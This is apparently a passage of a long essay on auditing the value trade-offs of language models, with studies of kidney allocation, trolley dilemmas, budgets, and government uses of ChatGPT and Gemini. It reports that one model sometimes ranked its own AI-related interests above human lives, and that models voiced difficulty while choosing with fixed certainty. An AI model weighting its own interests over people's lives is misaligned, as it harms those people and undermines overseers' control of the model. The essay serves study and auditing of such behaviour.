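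When models could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the direct questions, they did so between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. Allowing these answers made the two rankings more alike, and for Llama 3.1 405B the correlation between them rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that the forced answers mixed a few firm priorities with many arbitrary ones, and that the firm ones predicted how the model handled dilemmas.

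When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This drop may be partly due to how they calculated the rankings, rather than to inconsistency alone. They left out the neutral answers, so the rankings for some models were based on few choices.

In cost-benefit analysis, "equal" also implies a one-to-one exchange rate, while "it depends" implies that there is no rate until someone supplies more facts. A forced choice doesn't distinguish between these answers, but an auditor can do so by slightly improving one option. If the model really rated the two options as equal, it should then choose the improved one.

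### Letting the model reason first

In the original experiment, the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The lead author later reported, without giving figures, that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. The author likened the two sets of answers to a person's quick and considered judgments.

This is encouraging for models that have time to reason. But a system that has to respond within a fraction of a second might skip the reasoning and act on its quick judgments.

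Reasoning doesn't always make answers more reliable. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked five models to rate them. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions they tested, but this doesn't show which ratings were better. When GPT-5.4 chose between life stories, reasoning moved the value it put on a longer life further from the value humans put on it.

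### Newer models

Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT-4o. Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous researcher, ran a similar test on models that were new in late 2025. GPT-5 gave nearly equal weight to the lives of all racial groups except white people, whose lives it weighted about a twentieth as much. Grok 4 Fast weighted lives roughly equally across race and sex. These are one person's informal tests, some published in a partisan outlet, so the exact ratios deserve little confidence.

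Claude Haiku 4.5 gave "undocumented immigrants" the highest value of any immigration category and "illegal aliens" the second lowest, although the two phrases describe largely the same people. The model therefore can't have been applying one fixed value to those people's lives. It was at least partly reacting to the tone of the words, or to what they suggested about the person asking.

### Changing the task

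People usually ask a model for an essay, an article or a plan, and seldom ask it directly to compare two outcomes. The model still makes choices as it writes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the kind of task changes those choices.

Researchers gave five models the same pairs of options in five settings. In one setting, the model got only the question. In the others, it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. One experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself. Each model compared every pair of outcomes ten times in each order and setting, giving 122,500 answers. Together with an experiment on opinions about countries, the five models gave more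 than 1.2 million answers.

The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two. This fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models have a stable general ordering. However, 60.8 per cent of outcomes moved significantly up or down the ranking between at least two settings. World events such as nuclear war moved least, while human lives, animals and the AI's own interests were among the least stable.

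Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much one outcome was worth relative to another. For each pair, they divided one utility by the other in every setting and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. The largest was a median of 2.47 times the smallest. This median was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so more capable models were not more stable. The value of a human life relative to a large sum of money changed by a factor of 1.89.

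These ratios differ from the earlier exchange rates, so a ratio of two between the utilities of two outcomes doesn't mean that the model would trade two lives for one. Ratios can also change greatly when the denominator is close to zero. If one outcome has a utility of 2 and another moves from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio falls from 20 to 10 although the utilities have barely changed. This helps explain why some pairs shifted more than a hundredfold, and it makes the median a better guide than the extremes. Comparing the highest of five results with the lowest also exaggerates the typical change between two settings, which was about 1.55-fold.

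Random noise can't explain all of the inconsistency. In the experiment on countries, changing the setting significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's answers in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for rephrasing the question and 5 per cent for changing the amount of randomness in the model's output.

Some of the shifts would matter a great deal for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings, including the bare question. A safety test that used only the bare question would have missed this. The bare question was also the second most unusual of the five settings on this measure, after the Reddit post, so it can't be treated as an average of the others.

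The models' choices may have varied because the text was adapted to what the user probably wanted, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. The distinction may matter for a chatbot that writes essays, but a city that wants a recommendation has a problem in either case, because patients' need for a clinic doesn't depend on what kind of document the official requested. If the price of having a doctor nearby varied by a factor of 2.47, it could be £160 in one document and £395 in another. The clinics tie at about £235, so the two documents could recommend different clinics.

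### Checking prices against one another

A model's rankings can be free of circles while its prices are still inconsistent. Suppose it judges B to be worth $10 more than A, C to be worth $10 more than B, and C to be worth $500 more than A. The ranking is consistent, but the first two prices imply that C is worth only $20 more than A. Cost-benefit analysis adds up amounts, so it needs consistent prices as well as a consistent ranking.

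Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this in August 2026 with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave six models a short description of what a customer wanted and asked about prices in two ways:

- What is the most this customer would pay for an item?
- How much would the price of one offer have to change before the customer was indifferent between it and another?

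A model's estimates of what a person would pay for two options imply how much the price of the preferred one could rise before the person stopped preferring it. Suppose the model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $500 for flight A and $650 for flight B. If A costs $400 and B costs $450, the traveller gains $100 from A and $200 from B. The price of B could therefore rise by $100 before the traveller stopped preferring it, and a consistent model should give that figure when asked directly.

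Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and looked for the set of values that best fitted the average answers. They assumed nothing about which features of a flight or a room matter, so the fit could give each item any value. Every model still failed the consistency test. The table gives the share of 48 comparisons in which answers to the two kinds of question disagreed by more than chance would explain, and the share in which they clearly favoured opposite offers. It also gives the typical remaining error for hotels, as a percentage of the listed prices.

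| Model | Prices disagreed | Choice reversed | Error for hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 44.9% |

For flights and apartments, the remaining error was much smaller, between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent. Many of the disagreements would therefore be harmless in practice, and most did not change which offer the model favoured. But an error of about 6 per cent could still reverse a choice as close as the one between the clinics.

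Counting only statistically significant disagreements can make a model look more consistent than it is. Qwen had the largest error for hotels but the fewest such disagreements, probably because its answers varied so much that fewer of the differences stood out from the noise. An auditor who relied on that count alone would have ranked it as the most consistent model.

A second check compared a model's direct answer, for example from flight A to flight B, with the sum of its answers for several smaller steps, such as from A to M and then from M to B. The models differed more on this check, failing between 6.2 and 68.8 per cent of comparisons, and reversals were rare.

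The study includes no results from people for comparison. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, so models might be no worse than the customers they stand in for. The test also assumes that paying $50 more always makes an offer exactly $50 worse, which may be false for someone near the limit of their budget. This could explain some of the failures, but probably not all of them.

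### Consistent answers and good values

If a model gives two prices for the same thing that differ by $100, at least one of them must be wrong by $50 or more. The difference between the prices therefore sets a minimum on the error. But a model whose prices match could still be wrong by any amount, because it can give the same wrong price every time.

A system that always counted ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life would pass every test in this section. A program that answered "no preference" to everything would also pass, and so would one that always picked the alphabetically first district.

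The curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, U(N) = a ln N + b, shows how a consistent rule can be questionable even within a single country. Under this rule, saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds exactly as much utility as saving two people instead of one. Suppose a rescue plan has an equal chance of saving 10 people or 100, for an average of 55. If a model's choices between gambles followed the same curve, it would prefer a plan that was certain to save 32. Some people might agree with that choice, but city officials who wanted to save as many lives as possible on average would choose the first plan.

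Agreement between models is also weak evidence. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. If so, when three models choose the same clinic to build, their agreement supports that choice less than three independent judgments would.

They also showed that training can replace a model's values without making them much less orderly. They used a larger model to simulate American citizens with realistic backgrounds, collected these citizens' votes on thousands of choices, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match them. Its agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions it had not seen in training. The share of its open-ended answers that matched the option with the highest fitted utility fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. Because the citizens were simulated, the experiment doesn't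 show that real people would endorse the model's new values.

Consistency is still worth testing. If a model's trade-offs change with the wording of the question, a city can't know which values it is adopting, and an official who wants a particular answer can keep rephrasing the question until the model gives it. If the model's values are stable, people can at least examine them and object to them.

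### A short test for auditors

An auditor who wanted to check a model before a city used it for choices like the one between the clinics could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the questions, the number of repeats and the largest acceptable variation before starting. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, because an experimenter can otherwise pick the format that gives the desired result. For the clinics, the price per resident should stay on the same side of £235 throughout.
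2. Test the model in the job it will do, with the same instructions, documents and time to reason. Then try a few neighbouring tasks, such as a briefing, a letter to residents and a spreadsheet.
3. Change only things that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, their labels, and the words used for a group of people.
4. Ask each question with "equal" and "it depends" among the answers, and then again without them. Keep the two sets of results separate.
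5. Find exchange rates directly. Compare one person with one, then with two, five and ten, and note where the choice changes. This avoids relying on a fitted curve.
6. Get each important price by two routes, for example by asking for two values separately and then asking for the difference between them.
7. Repeat each question often enough to tell a lean from noise. If 20 answers split evenly, the margin of error (one standard error) is about 11 percentage points. With 100 answers it is 5.
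8. Report how many final decisions changed, and by how much the worst-affected group would lose. Then pay someone else to look for a wording that breaks the result, and run the whole test again whenever the developer updates the model.

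## Comparing a model's allocation choices with people's

A model can pass every consistency test and still weigh people's interests in a way that hardly anyone would accept. Researchers check for this by giving models and people the same choices and comparing their answers. Some of the most detailed comparisons are about allocating kidneys for transplant.

### Two patients and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared how nine models and people chose between two patients who needed the only available kidney. The researchers told the models that whoever missed out would probably die within a year, and described each patient by age, number of dependent children, and drinks per day before diagnosis. The patients differed in one trait in nine of the 14 pairs and in several traits in the other five. Each model answered the full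 set 60 times. People's answers to the same pairs came from an earlier study.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their developers have all since released newer models, so the results describe a past generation.

When only age or drinking differed, the models nearly always agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less about dependents. Given two non-drinking 32-year-olds, one with one child and the other with two, GPT-4o always chose the parent of two, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the parent of one in 92 per cent of its answers.

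The models' answers also varied much less than people's. People went against their group's most common choice in 17.3 per cent of answers, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent for the models. But this compares many people with one model answering many times, and a single person answering 60 times might not vary much either. Dickerson and colleagues reply that anyone using such a system would put every case to the same model, so the relevant measure is that model's own spread. That is a good reason to measure the model's spread, but the human figure still measures disagreement between people, not each person's uncertainty.

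A model can give the same answer 60 times without having a settled preference. Llama 3.3 almost never departed from its usual choice, yet it chose the other patient in two of the 14 pairs when the researchers described patient B first. Claude 3.5 Haiku switched in five pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. All the switches were in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents.

### When the patients' traits conflict

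A second experiment tested which traits mattered most. The researchers invented eight patients, one for each combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (healthy or in remission from skin cancer). Each model judged all 28 possible pairs 30 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 289 people.

Models and people both ranked the two young, light drinkers highest and the two old, heavy drinkers lowest. For the cases in between, people tended to put youth ahead of light drinking, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma and Llama tended to put light drinking first. But when each question came in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put youth first.

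The two DeepSeek models preferred the younger patient regardless of other traits. Dickerson and colleagues compare this to alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. But adding up points for each trait could produce the same ranking. With 4 points for youth, 2 for light drinking and 1 for good health, every young patient scores at least 4 and every old patient at most 3. To find out whether age always came first, researchers would need to test smaller age gaps, such as a 50-year-old heavy drinker against a 52-year-old who rarely drinks.

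A third experiment used harder cases, with data from 150 people. When one patient was better on every trait, more than 90 per cent of people typically agreed on whom to choose, and so did the models. When the traits conflicted, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time spent waiting and obesity.

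When one patient is better on every trait, any rule that counts each trait in the right direction will favor that patient, however strange its weights are. A model's agreement with people on these easy cases is therefore little evidence that it would agree with them on hard ones.

### Coin flips and further training

Dickerson and colleagues also let models and people flip a coin instead of choosing. People did so across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, though much less than people. Replacing the coin option with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin when the researchers made their output very random, but much of that output was gibberish.

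The models weren't necessarily missing something. People may flip a coin because they find two claims equally strong, or only because they don't want to be responsible for a death. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests the second explanation in Fetzer's Penn State news article *Who gets the kidney?* (2026). A model without this reluctance may still have detected that the case was close.

The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58.0 to 76.7 per cent correct, and from 45.2 to 65.8 per cent when people could also flip a coin. After training, it was about as accurate as a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases with a short series of yes-or-no questions, which scored 77.6 and 64.4 per cent on the same tests.

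After training, the models did flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also failed to flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

Examples of one person's choices helped even less. The researchers showed larger models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5 to 57.2 per cent. A small statistical model fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82.4 per cent, so the examples contained a usable pattern that GPT-4o missed.

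### When blame is the only difference

Three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), later got what looks like the opposite result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They tested 12 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They ran seven of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 versions.

This time the two patients were identical except that one had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, which can lead to kidney failure. That patient had since stopped, and a doctor expected both to recover equally well and live equally long. Models and people could give the kidney to either patient or decide at random.

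| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to the blameless patient | 67.6% | about 16% |
| Decided at random | about 29% | 82.6% |
| Rated it unfair to decide by past behaviour (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |

The wording of the random option doesn't explain the contrast with the first study. When the researchers replaced "decide randomly" with a coin flip for five of the models, the models still chose the random option 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.3 per cent under the original wording.

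Hosseini and colleagues explain that the patients in the first study differed in traits that many people think should count, such as age, while those in the second differed only in blame. This seems to conflict with the first study's results, because some of its pairs differed only in drinking, and the models nearly always chose the lighter drinker. But the models may have been treating drinking as a medical risk, since a heavy drinker might benefit less from a new kidney. The second study removed that reason by giving both patients the same prospects.

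Newer training could also be part of the explanation, since only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies. Running the newer models on the original 14 pairs would help separate the two explanations. The format also mattered, as the models chose at random 83 per cent of the time when they answered many questions in one conversation, but 64 per cent when each question was asked separately.

The study's title refers to models that blame a patient as much as people do but don't act on it, and the results support this when the patient knew about the risk. In those stories, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.1 out of 7, close to the human average of 5.2, but gave the kidney to the blameless patient only 24 per cent of the time. The models' overall average was lower, at 3.9, because their ratings dropped sharply in stories where the patient could not easily have known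 about the risk.

Five models also explained their choices. When a model rated the patient highly responsible but still decided at random, its explanation acknowledged the responsibility and appealed to fairness in 97 per cent of the 279 cases. Written reasons can be misleading, and these were sorted by a fairly crude keyword search, but they fit the models' choices and ratings of unfairness. A few models behaved differently, including Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the blameless patient, and GPT-5.4 mini, which chose the patient who was to blame in about a fifth of its answers.

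### Certainty in tragic trade-offs

Deciding at random is one way to handle a hard choice. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard study, found models doing the reverse and picking the same side almost every time. In April 2025 they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.2 90B, 15 times each, on three kinds of choice:

- A routine trade-off sets one everyday good against another, such as higher pay against a shorter commute.
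- A taboo trade-off sets a moral value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit.
- A tragic trade-off sets two moral values against each other, as when a company can afford to make its factory safer or to reduce its pollution, but not both.

The models rated the tragic choices about twice as difficult as the taboo ones (4.7 against 2.3) and about as difficult as the routine ones (4.9). People in earlier research found the tragic choices hardest and split roughly evenly between the options. The models picked the same option in 52 of the 60 tragic trials and chose neither option in six. They favoured protection from immediate danger, such as factory accidents or floods.

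Hubbard and colleagues see this as a kind of duplicity, in which the models appear to agonise and then choose as if the answer were easy. Kidd, in the Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, calls the ambivalence "purely superficial", though he also describes the chatbots as "now outdated".

A model that calls a choice difficult but always decides it the same way is not necessarily being duplicitous, because a choice can be painful without being close. A doctor with one ventilator may find it agonising to save two patients in turn and let a third die, and still do so every time. It is also not a mistake to keep choosing the same side when two options are on a par. The danger is that a user who sees the model express difficulty will assume that it weighed the case afresh.

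The experiment also used only two tragic cases, and the favoured option came first in both. When models took a side in the routine choices, they chose the first option 26 times and the second three times, so a tendency to pick the first option may explain part of the result.

### Telling a model how to weigh lives

A court or ministry using a model would want it to follow the law, whatever it would choose by default. In the discussion paper *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested whether instructions could make models do this. They collected 65,575 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, all now old models, to 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas. The human answers used for comparison came from earlier experiments and an online game.

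Without instructions, the models sacrificed some people to save others in 64 per cent of answers, compared with 52 per cent for people. The gap was often much larger in individual dilemmas. The researchers then added one of three principles to the question. The table shows how often the two later models intervened, and how often GPT-3.5 refused to decide.

| Instruction | GPT-4 intervened | o3-mini intervened | GPT-3.5 refused |
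|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% | 24% |
| Never weigh lives against each other | 70% | 13% | 69% |
| Balance dignity against lives saved | 89% | 73% | 80% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% | 5% |

The ban on weighing lives barely changed GPT-4's choices. Even under the ban, it almost always chose to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others. The later o3-mini obeyed the ban completely in this case, but when told to save as many lives as possible, it chose to kill the patient every time.

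Laws don't always follow majority opinion. Engel and colleagues cite Germany's constitutional court, which struck down a law allowing the government to shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people in a building. A model advising a German court would have to respect that ruling even if most people disagreed with it. Engel and colleagues argue that elected lawmakers should decide when the law departs from public opinion, and that the designers of a language model have no authority to do so.

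### Dividing a national budget

Governments also make trade-offs between large groups, such as pensioners and people who can't find a home. In April 2026, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany between 12 areas (*Social Policy of Large Language Models*, 2026). Each model did this six times per country, giving 48 budgets. The researchers compared them with approximate figures for actual European spending.

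| Area | Models' average | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% in Spain, 14.1% in Germany | 40–45% |
| Health | about 18.6% | 25–30% |
| Employment | about 11.2% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 8.7% in Spain, 8.2% in Germany | 1–3% |

Spain's budget in the experiment was $390 billion, so the models' average would leave pensions and older people with about $60 billion instead of at least $156 billion. Allocations also differed between models. Claude gave this area 25.6 per cent of Spain's budget, compared with 7.9 per cent from GPT-4o. Only Claude's spending priorities differed much between the two countries.

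Part of the gap arises because the models also had to fund education, justice, the environment and other areas that make up little or none of the actual spending figures. If we count only pensions, health, families, employment and housing, pensions get about a quarter of the models' money and about half of actual spending, which narrows the gap from a factor of about three to about two.

Actual spending is also a poor test of what a country should do. It reflects past promises to pensioners, which a government can't easily break, and housing may well deserve more than 2 per cent. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suspect that the models follow public debate, where housing and jobs get more attention than pensions. That would explain the pattern, though the experiment didn't test it. The results show that an official who asked one of these models for a draft budget would get a radical proposal,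 perhaps without any warning that it was radical.

### What agreement with people is evidence of

Agreement with people shows that a model can predict common opinion, and perhaps that people would accept its decisions. It is weaker evidence that the decisions are right. According to Fetzer, the participants in the kidney studies had no specified medical training, and Dickerson and colleagues note that most of them came from Western countries.

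Majorities can also be wrong. In the study of blame, people held a patient about equally responsible whether the patient had known about the danger or could not easily have found out. The models blamed the uninformed patient much less, which is easier to defend. Training a model to match the majority here would teach it to blame people for risks they could not easily have discovered.

Disagreement is still a useful warning. If a model chooses a different clinic from the one most residents prefer, the city should find out why before acting. The model's choice may account for a consequence that the residents missed, or it may leave out something they care about, such as how long patients have already waited.

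Researchers who want models to reflect the full range of human opinion must also decide whether a model should copy the spread of people's choices or always make the most common one. Suppose 83 per cent of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients and 17 per cent to the older. A system that copied this spread would choose the older patient in 17 of every 100 identical cases. It would agree with a randomly chosen person only 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72 per cent, of the time, while a system that always chose the younger patient would agree 83 per cent of the time. Copying the spread is a weighted lottery, and nobody has given a reason for setting each patient's chance to the share of people who would choose them.

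The spread in people's choices is more useful as information. Dickerson and colleagues advise showing users several plausible recommendations and how common each one is. A doctor who learns that 17 per cent of people would choose differently knows the choice is disputable and can look for the minority's reasons, though the percentages alone don't show which side has better reasons.

Being decisive can be a virtue, since patients with the same claim should get the same treatment. It becomes false confidence when the model's choice depends on who is mentioned first in the question, or when the model presents a disputed value as a fact. Such advice can also influence people. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments in which people who talked with a politically biased model shifted their budget choices towards its bias. If a city's residents had already consulted the model, their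 agreement with it would be weaker evidence that its advice was good.

A justified answer includes a reason that others can examine, and the model should apply that reason in other cases. As with the liver formula, an auditor can check this by changing one fact. If a model's stated reason for choosing the lighter drinker is that the kidney will last longer, the auditor can specify that it would last equally long in either patient. If the model still chooses the lighter drinker, its stated reason does not fully explain the choice.

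## Deciding which trade-offs to hand to a machine

An auditor could find that a model's stated reasons hold up and still object to letting it allocate kidneys. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the best-known objection of this kind in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' sentences into questions. He was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved with it.

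In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's summary of the book describes deciding as a computation that someone could eventually program, and choosing as the product of judgment, which can take account of emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. Weizenbaum thought that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, and that people should therefore never let them make important decisions.

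The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) between judgment and "reckoning", the calculating power that AI systems already have. Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes a definition of judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", which must also suit the situation. A system with judgment must care whether it understands the world correctly. Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where they needed judgment, and would gradually come to expect only reckoning from one another.

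### Whether machines can judge, and whether they should

Weizenbaum distinguished the claim that machines can't judge from the claim that they shouldn't, even if they can. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

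The claim that machines can't judge looks weaker now than it did in 1976, at least for the parts we can test. Language models compare unlike goods in words, without a formula. They have written compromises that readers preferred to human ones, and in the study of blame they separated a patient's responsibility from the patient's claim to a kidney. Current systems do much of what we expect from judgment, but not dependably. The relative values they assign change when the task changes from a news article to a school essay, and one model valued the same group of people differently under two names.

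Mitchell thinks Smith's verdict is still true, because chatbots have no self with anything at stake. It is hard to see what experiment could settle this, because if judgment requires caring by definition, no performance can prove that a machine has judgment. It would be more useful for the city to ask whether caring changes what a decision-maker does. An official who cares about dialysis patients might notice something odd in a bid and call the hospital. Researchers could test whether a model does the same.

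Weizenbaum's other argument applies however capable the machine is. He wrote in 1972 that when a computer decides, no human is responsible for "what the machine says", so nobody has a basis for challenging it. Sarah Meredith faced a similar problem when she found that she could not appeal against her liver score. But a simple formula produced that score, and the people who ran the scheme chose not to offer an appeal. They could have given her one by changing the procedure, but not by using a better machine.

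### The record of human judgment

People often fall short of the ideal in Smith's definition. People who compared the same two life stories twice sometimes changed their choice, and before 2018 a liver patient's chances depended partly on the habits of the local transplant centre. To justify keeping a person in charge, we need to know how often people use their judgment well and how much harm follows when they don't, not just that they are capable of it.

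Some moral theories reject the distinction. A utilitarian who thinks the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being has no reason to object if the system that finds it doesn't care about the people affected.

Human reasons can also be harder to inspect than a machine's. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) describes how two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They gave it descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. DOGE adopted the answers wholesale to cancel more than 1,400 grants. ChatGPT had flagged one documentary for exploring an event that affected Black civil rights.

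In May 2026 a federal court ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. Ascher points out that such blunt evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases. If the two staff members had read the descriptions themselves and kept their thoughts private, the court would probably have had less evidence. But people approved every cancellation, so the case also shows how little protection a human in the process can provide.

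The government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers. The court replied that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were "the Government's own". This partly answers Weizenbaum, because a court or legislature can make someone responsible for a machine's output.

### Comparing criteria for delegation

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, rejects two rules for delegating decisions to machines. The first is to delegate small decisions and keep big ones, but we already let programs trade stocks, assess loans and drive cars. The second is to keep only personal decisions. If a machine could correctly identify the best job for someone, it would be absurd to ignore its recommendation because the decision was personal. And some impersonal questions, such as whether scarce treatment should go to the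 worst-off or to those who would benefit most, may have no correct answer.

Kozlovski's own criterion builds on Ruth Chang's work on options that are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Someone choosing between careers in music and accountancy may face such a choice. Kozlovski argues that this person creates the answer, as an author would, rather than discovering it, as a detective would. Choosing music means committing to being someone who puts art before security, and letting an algorithm choose gives up the power to make that commitment.

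This is persuasive about careers. It works less well as a general test, because many choices between options on a par are trivial, such as which dessert to order, and people lose little by letting a program make them. The argument also addresses who should choose, not who would choose better, since neither option is a mistake. And a community can make its commitment once, in a rule, and let a machine apply it. A council that votes to put the worst-off first has made its own commitment, even if software then ranks 10,000 applications.

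Benk and Sokol describe choices like the council's as second-order decisions, which settle how to make other decisions. Delegating is one way to do this. Others are adopting a rule, taking small steps and picking at random. They also separate making a choice from setting its structure, meaning the goals, options and criteria. When the world is small, people can set the structure and let a machine make the choice. When it is large, setting the structure is the hard part, and a machine can help but shouldn't make the final decision about what to include.

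*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) offers a more practical test, which is to match the amount of review to how serious a mistake would be, and to avoid using a model where checking its answer takes as much work as producing it. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but checking that it fits every relevant decision means doing the research again.

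| Criterion | What it guards against | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Careless handling of serious decisions | A machine may do better than people when a lot is at stake |
| Small world | Missing options and outcomes | Nobody can be sure the list is complete |
| Comparable values | Losing the power to set priorities | People can set priorities once and delegate the rest |
| Reversible errors | Permanent harm | Some errors never come to light |
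| Answerability | Errors that nobody owns | An official can sign without reading |

The stakes matter mainly in combination with the other criteria. A high-stakes decision may be safe to delegate if its errors show up quickly and someone can undo them. Errors that fall on people who have no way to complain may make even a lower-stakes decision unsafe to delegate.

### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

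In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Gemini, Google's language model, could draft federal rules. According to ProPublica, which revealed the plan the following month, one attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

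The argument for the plan is speed, since rules can take years and delaying a safety rule can also lead to deaths. But the presenter reportedly dismissed most of a rule's preamble, where an agency explains its reasons, as "word salad". An agency that leaves the preamble to a model may never work out its own reasons for the trade-off. The sample Gemini produced at the demonstration also seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

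Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. Bridget Dooling, a law professor, thought it made sense to try such tools, but very sceptically. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America was more worried about who would do the checking, since the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers. The advocacy group Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, but Skerry (2026) makes policy recommendations in a memo for the group because agencies are using it anyway.

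Rules about freight trains and gas pipelines do badly on most of the criteria. The stakes are high, the possible accidents are hard to list, and the rules trade money against lives. However, a draft rule is easy to reverse. Officials, the White House and the public can examine it before it takes effect, so a bad draft does little harm if they have time to find its faults.

At the planned pace, experts may not be able to review drafts carefully. Zerzan said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, so one employee could produce 24 in an eight-hour day. If a careful review takes one expert two weeks, reviewing that day's drafts would take 48 weeks. Ascher proposes that agencies generate no more than people can review.

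The way an agency sets up the review matters too. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes a program that would recommend keeping or deleting each federal housing rule, with staff making the final decision. The instructions made elimination the default and required anyone who disagreed to write down a reason, so a tired reviewer would tend to approve deletions. DOGE also estimated that people currently need about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 public comments. That is 1.3 seconds per comment, which isn't believable unless nearly all are duplicates.

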